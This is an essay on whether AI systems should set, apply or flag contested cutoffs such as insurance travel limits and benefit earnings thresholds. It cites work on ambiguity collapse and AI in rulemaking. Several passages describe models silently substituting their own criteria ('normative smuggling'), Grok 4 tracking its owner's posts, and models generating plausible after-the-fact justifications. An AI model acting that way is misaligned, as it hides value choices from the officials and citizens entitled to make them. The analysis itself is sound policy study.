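In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this behaviour "ambiguity collapse". It happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about what the term should mean. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. Like "tall" in Kolber's line of a hundred women, the law's phrase has no clear boundary, so somebody had to decide where to draw one.

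Officials settle vague terms all the time, but the paper argues that a model is different because it may answer the same question for many people, users tend to treat its confident prose as final, and there is usually no named author or appeal procedure. The paper calls one resulting harm "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and the result looks neutral. It also accepts that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful at all.

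The paper describes the failure that flagging is supposed to prevent. If an official asks a model whether a carer with irregular shifts earns more than £204 a week, and the model averages her pay over a month without saying so, neither the official nor the carer will know that there was a choice to make. The paper is a conceptual argument illustrated with examples and tests no models, so it can't show how often this happens in public offices.

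## Should AI set, apply or flag contested cutoffs?

Since May 2026, American states that run their own insurance marketplaces have been free to choose how far health plans may make members travel for care. Suppose an official in one of these states has to choose the limit for rural members seeing a psychiatrist, with help from an AI system. She could have the system set the limit, apply one she has chosen, or flag what is at stake and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it. Each role makes sense for some cutoffs.

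### Letting AI choose the number

People often set cutoffs with little evidence, and AI could draw on much more. CMS lowered its rural percentage from 90 to 85 without estimating how much farther patients would travel. An AI system could estimate the extra distance for every address in a state, at every limit from 10 to 100 miles, and update the estimates whenever a psychiatrist retired. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment suggests that machine learning could help agencies decide what their rules should say by finding patterns in large amounts of data.

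AI might make a single limit unnecessary. *The Death of Rules and Standards*, by Casey and Niblett, predicts a new form of law, the microdirective. Lawmakers would state a goal, and software would turn it into a vast catalogue of simple commands and send each person the one for her situation. That command would be as clear as a rule and would fit her case as well as a standard. *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, also by Casey and Niblett, compares a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clunky rule, and describes smart traffic lights, which respond to traffic, as an early form of microdirective. A microdirective on the distance to a psychiatrist might set a limit of 10 miles for a member who can't drive and 60 for one who has a car and likes video appointments.

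Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American law could accommodate delegation to machine-learning systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what to maximise, so its instructions would be much more precise than those given to most agencies. Courts distrust delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, but Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm optimises only for the objective officials give it. Officials can also reject its answer or switch it off. Coglianese (2021) adds in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of such algorithms might serve democratic accountability better than the present system.

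This defence is weaker for a language model. If the official simply asks what the limit should be, she hasn't given the model an objective function, so its answer will reflect weights she never chose. In the emergency-triage experiment, those weights varied with the model and its level of reasoning. They may also reflect a company's interests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose answers tracked Musk's posts.

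Even advocates of AI-made rules want people to decide how much each aim counts. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm designed only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Similarly, one designed only to shorten journeys would require a psychiatrist in every village, and one designed only to hold down premiums would require none. Lawmakers who weigh these aims have made most of the value judgment before the algorithm sets a cutoff.

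Stating the weights can also make agreement harder. In Kerr's imagined committee on unemployment benefits, five people, each with a different aim, might all accept the same weekly payment but would probably never agree on a formula that ranked their aims. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that models which need one explicit objective can break up coalitions that held together because their goals were vague. Casey and Niblett expect ordinary lawmaking to survive where people disagree about a law's purpose, as they do about criminal sentencing, but also ask whether a law is legitimate if nobody can identify its purpose. A law can be legitimate even if people agreed to it for different reasons, as long as they had the authority to do so.

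Casey and Niblett suggest getting around the problem by training an algorithm to predict what past judges would have decided. It would copy the weights in their decisions without anybody having to state them. But it would also copy their shared biases, and the law would stop developing as fewer people made new decisions. An algorithm trained on existing travel limits would have the same weakness, because officials set many of those limits to suit a shortage of doctors.

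A number that keeps changing is a problem for insurers, who sign contracts with doctors months ahead, and for patients, who need to know what they can demand. Coglianese and Lehr think that if an agency reran an algorithm on new data and got a different number, it would normally need a new rulemaking, unless it had good cause to skip one. An agency could instead adopt a rule that lets the algorithm update the number continuously, but they accept that this might conflict with the agency's duty to give reasons. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) imagines a worse case, in which nobody can explain how the system works but prosecutors still use people's disobedience as evidence against them.

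Casey and Niblett answer that the command can be simple even if the calculation isn't, since a driver only has to see red or green. That is persuasive for traffic lights, where a mistake delays a driver by a minute and everyone at the junction sees the same signal. It is less persuasive for a woman whose limit is 60 miles when her neighbour's is 20, because she knows her limit but can't tell whether it's right.

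More data may not settle the factual questions either. Coglianese and Lehr note that historical data were collected under a different rule. Records of journeys under a 60-mile limit don't show how many insurers would leave the state under a 30-mile one. Regulators could simulate the insurers' responses, but they often know too little about an industry to do that realistically.

### Rules drafted in 20 minutes

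American agencies already use AI for parts of rulemaking. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to rescind. Notice & Comment discusses how the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator use another tool, SweetREX. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule.

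The Transportation Department has a more ambitious plan to draft rules with AI, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted staff to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

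Newer models write much better drafts, so the missing text may matter less now than who chooses the numbers. None of these accounts describes an agency letting AI pick a cutoff. But a rule on brake inspections has to specify how often they happen, and an official who asks AI for a complete draft will probably get a number and a fluent justification for it.

Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that American courts require an agency to give its true reasons, not plausible ones it made up afterwards. A language model makes it very easy to produce made-up reasons. CMS could presumably have obtained an equally polished defence of 80, 85 or 90 percent within minutes. Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that without better incentives, AI may give agencies better-looking justifications but not better decisions. Caputo, whose optimism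 Broughel was answering, agrees that the incentives matter. A simple safeguard would be for an official to choose the number and record her reasons before a model drafts anything.

Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by the law professor Bridget Dooling, who writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that readers may not detect it. Someone who wanted to challenge a rule because the agency used AI wouldn't know which rule to challenge.

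### Applying a number that somebody else chose

The official could instead choose the limit herself and have software check the plans. Software can test hundreds of networks in a day and apply the same limit to large and small insurers. The people with legal authority over the limit also remain the ones who set it. CMS already works this way, so agencies have more experience with this role than with the other two.

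A 30-mile limit doesn't settle how to measure distance, round numbers or treat missing data. A member might live 28 miles from a psychiatrist in a straight line and 41 miles by road. CMS rounds 1.36 doctors up to 2, while rounding to the nearest whole number would give 1. Suppose a plan lists 100 psychiatrists, and when the state asks whether they take new patients, 60 say yes, 15 say no and 25 don't reply. The plan has 85 psychiatrists if non-replies count as yes and 60 if they count as no, so whoever programs the software may decide whether the plan passes by choosing how to count them.

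In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues find the same difficulty in software that learns from past records. Policy goals often come from political compromises, so they are hard to translate into the defined objective that a model needs. The paper gives the example of an employment office choosing which job seekers get extra support. The office could help everyone who is likely to benefit, or rank people and help as many as it has places for. Its model might also assume that the labour market won't change, and become unreliable when it does. An agency has to make all these choices even if it thinks it is only applying a policy.

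But officials can settle most of them in advance. They could list every point the rule leaves open, decide each one, publish the list and have the software stop at any case it doesn't cover. AI could help to write the list. The agency could give the same regulation to several models, ask each to write a program that applies it, and run all the programs on the same thousand cases. Wherever the results differed, either a program would have a bug or the regulation would have a gap. This test might have exposed the averaging in Robodebt, since at least one program would probably have used fortnightly earnings, as the law required. It would miss any open point that all the programs handled the same way, so people would still have to read the code or a plain description of it.

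### Returning the choice to an official

If AI flags a contested choice, it returns the decision to the people entitled to make it, who can still use its analysis. AI developers say they want roughly this behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should give balanced information on contested questions and stay within the scope of what people have authorised. They should also point out when a course of action seems mistaken, but respect the person's final decision. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly calls for an objective point of view and for work within an agreed scope.

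These documents describe what the companies intend, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that such documents are full of deliberately ambiguous principles. A principle about contested questions also helps only if the model recognises that a question is contested. It would probably treat a question about abortion as contested, but it can easily mistake "How far should rural patients travel?" for a technical question. In the experiment with missing costs, small models needed training to notice gaps reliably, even when asked about them in the prompt.

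Too many flags would be useless. CMS's regulation has limits for 43 kinds of provider in five types of county, each in minutes and miles, which makes 430 numbers. An official who got 430 warnings would soon stop reading them. The system should rank the numbers by how many people would be treated differently under another reasonable value, and by how much the difference would matter to them. The 85 percent requirement would come near the top because it applies to every specialty in most rural areas. The limit for a rarely used specialty in one type of county could go in an appendix.

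A menu of options also influences the person who reads it. If the system offers 30, 45 and 60 miles, 45 looks moderate, but if it offers 45, 60 and 75, 60 does. The system can reduce this effect, though not remove it, by showing results across the whole range and explaining why it picked those three options. An official can still question a menu more easily than a single number, because she can see the alternatives.

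She may also want a recommendation, and a system that doesn't give one isn't much help to someone with 20 other decisions to make that week. But she may then stop thinking about what she wants. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher Nguyen's account of American law schools. Applicants used to visit them and work out what they valued in a legal education, but once a single ranking became the default, they could rely on it instead. A conditional recommendation reduces this risk because it names a priority that she has to accept or reject. But if she accepts every recommendation unchanged for a year, the system is in effect setting the numbers.

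### Sixty miles, or three limits

Suppose the state has 40,000 marketplace members in rural counties, and plans must have a psychiatrist within the distance limit for 90 percent of those members. All the figures for this state are invented, and for simplicity they treat the plans as one network. The official asks the AI system for the right limit, and it answers "60 miles".

That answer is defensible because it matches the federal limit for psychiatrists in rural Medicare Advantage networks. But the official can't tell whether it came from the federal limit, an effort to keep costs down or something else. She also doesn't learn what effect a 45-mile limit would have had.

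A better answer would start with three limits.

| Limit | Members beyond it now | Members plans must bring within it | Yearly cost to plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 miles | 14,000 | 10,000 | $9 million |
| 45 miles | 8,000 | 4,000 | $2.4 million |
| 60 miles | 3,200 | None | None |

The third column is smaller than the second because the 90 percent rule lets plans leave 4,000 members outside any limit. The AI should say who those people are likely to be. If 5,000 of the 8,000 members beyond 45 miles live in a few mountain counties, insurers will probably sign psychiatrists first in places where it is easier, and most of the mountain residents will still be more than 45 miles from one. The official might then want an outer limit for everyone, like the one in Tennessee's Medicaid programme.

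She also needs to know who can set the limit. The federal change removed an obligation without replacing it. In this invented state, the law requires "reasonable access" and lets the insurance commissioner set numbers by regulation after public comment. So the official can propose a limit but can't adopt one. A system that gave her a number to use would have helped her exceed her authority.

The answer should also cover what is uncertain. Where psychiatrists are scarce, they could raise their fees, which would add to the cost, and some of those on the map may be inactive or unable to take new patients. The answer should therefore mention that a maximum waiting time might do more good than any travel limit.

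Finally, the system can recommend a limit. Moving from 60 miles to 45 would cost $2.4 million and bring 4,000 people within the limit, or $600 each. Moving from 45 to 30 would cost another $6.6 million and bring 6,000 more people within a limit, or $1,100 each. If plans passed the whole cost on to these 40,000 members, each would pay about $5 a month more at 45 miles and nearly $19 more at 30. If the commissioner has said that she wants shorter journeys but won't spend more than $1,000 a person, the system should recommend 45 miles. If her priority is to avoid any rise in premiums, it should recommend 60.

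The official can now disagree with something specific. She may think $1,000 is too little for a patient with schizophrenia, or that the state should pay instead of the members. Patients and insurers can make the same arguments when the commissioner invites comments. The longer answer might take ten minutes to read, which is worthwhile for a limit that could last for years.

### When each role is suitable

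AI should set a cutoff only if a bad number would do little harm before someone corrected it, and if the goal is clear enough to leave little room for value judgments. Los Angeles uses machine learning to time its traffic lights. According to Coglianese and Lehr, no official there can really explain why a given light changes when it does, and this seems acceptable because a driver who gets a bad red light loses very little. A legislature could also let AI set a more important number within a narrow range, for instance by letting an agency's software adjust a limit once a year by up to five miles to meet a published target.

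Caputo thinks AI could reasonably do much of the work of setting thresholds if it has clear guidance and follows a required process, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. He also suggests that people may need to design the most critical thresholds themselves, or closely supervise AI that designs them. He is writing about when AI companies should test their systems for danger, so his argument applies to public benefits only by analogy. Still, it supports the same division of work as the psychiatrist example.

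AI can sometimes apply a cutoff even when the stakes are high. The £204 earnings limit matters a great deal to a carer, but if her pay is steady, software can apply the limit safely as long as she can see the figures it used, correct them and get back any money she lost. Robodebt showed that a clear rule isn't enough without those protections.

Flagging is best when people dispute the goal itself and the cutoff affects enough people to justify an official's time. AI can need more than one role in the same scheme, as the carer's case shows.

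| Cutoff | Harm from a mistake | Can officials undo it? | Is the goal clear? | Can people contest the result? | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of a traffic light | A short wait | It soon passes | Mostly | Seldom worth it | Set |
| £204 limit, steady pay | Lost allowance or a debt | Yes, by repaying her | Yes | Yes, before a tribunal | Apply |
| Averaging period for irregular pay | Lost allowance or a debt | Yes, if she finds out | No | Only if she learns of it | Flag |
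| Travel limit for psychiatrists | Missed treatment | Only partly | No | Yes, during public comment | Flag, then apply |
| Risk cutoff for jail before trial | Needless jail or a new crime | No | No | Partly | Flag |

Officials are sometimes rushed and copy a neighbouring state's number, and an AI system that had studied every address would probably choose better for some cutoffs. But an official can get nearly all of that analysis from a good set of options and still spend an hour making the choice herself. The case for letting AI set the number is therefore strongest where officials don't have even that hour for each decision, as with thousands of traffic lights, and weakest for a number that changes once in several years.

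### Cases just beside the line

Even when AI only applies a cutoff, a person should review some of the results. Closeness to the cutoff is, on its own, a poor way to choose which ones. A carer who earns £204.01 from one employer, with steady pay and no expenses, is over the limit, and a reviewer would have nothing to check. If another carer earns the same amount but nobody has decided whether she may deduct £6 for work clothes, that decision determines whether she is over the limit. Someone whose average is £20 over the limit may also need a review if her pay rises and falls by £100 a week.

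The software should therefore apply the rule and alert a person when a plausible mistake in the data, or another lawful reading of the rule, would change the result. The agency should write that test down, because the models in the escalation experiment had very different cutoffs for escalating to a person. If an agency only told a model to refer difficult cases, its policy would depend on which model it used.

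An agency that can't judge each case this way could review everyone within a fixed distance of the limit. Suppose 400 carers are within £5 of it and 1,600 are within £20, and each review takes 15 minutes (these figures are invented). Reviewing the narrow band would take 100 hours and the wide one 400. Either band creates another cutoff, because a carer £5.01 from the limit gets no review under the narrow one. The agency can soften the new cutoff by letting anyone ask for a review and by checking a random sample of the rest.

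The alerts should cover both sides of the limit. A reviewer who sees only carers just above it will miss overpayments that later become debts, and one who sees only carers just below it will miss mistakes that cost carers money. Someone also has to decide whether to keep paying a carer while she waits for a review. Continuing to pay her may build up a debt, and stopping may leave her short of money for food. The department could keep paying and promise not to reclaim any overpayment that builds up because its review is late.

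An alert can't help a carer who really is 1p over the limit if the law allows no exceptions, but her case can still be useful to the people who set the limit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a model hides the grey area when it forces borderline cases into a definite category. An agency can prevent this by recording how far each person was from the cutoff as well as whether they passed. When the minimum wage rose faster than the earnings limit and put one carer 15p over it, many others on the same wage and hours may have crossed the limit in the same week. Ministers could have seen the problem within a month from a count of people just over the limit.
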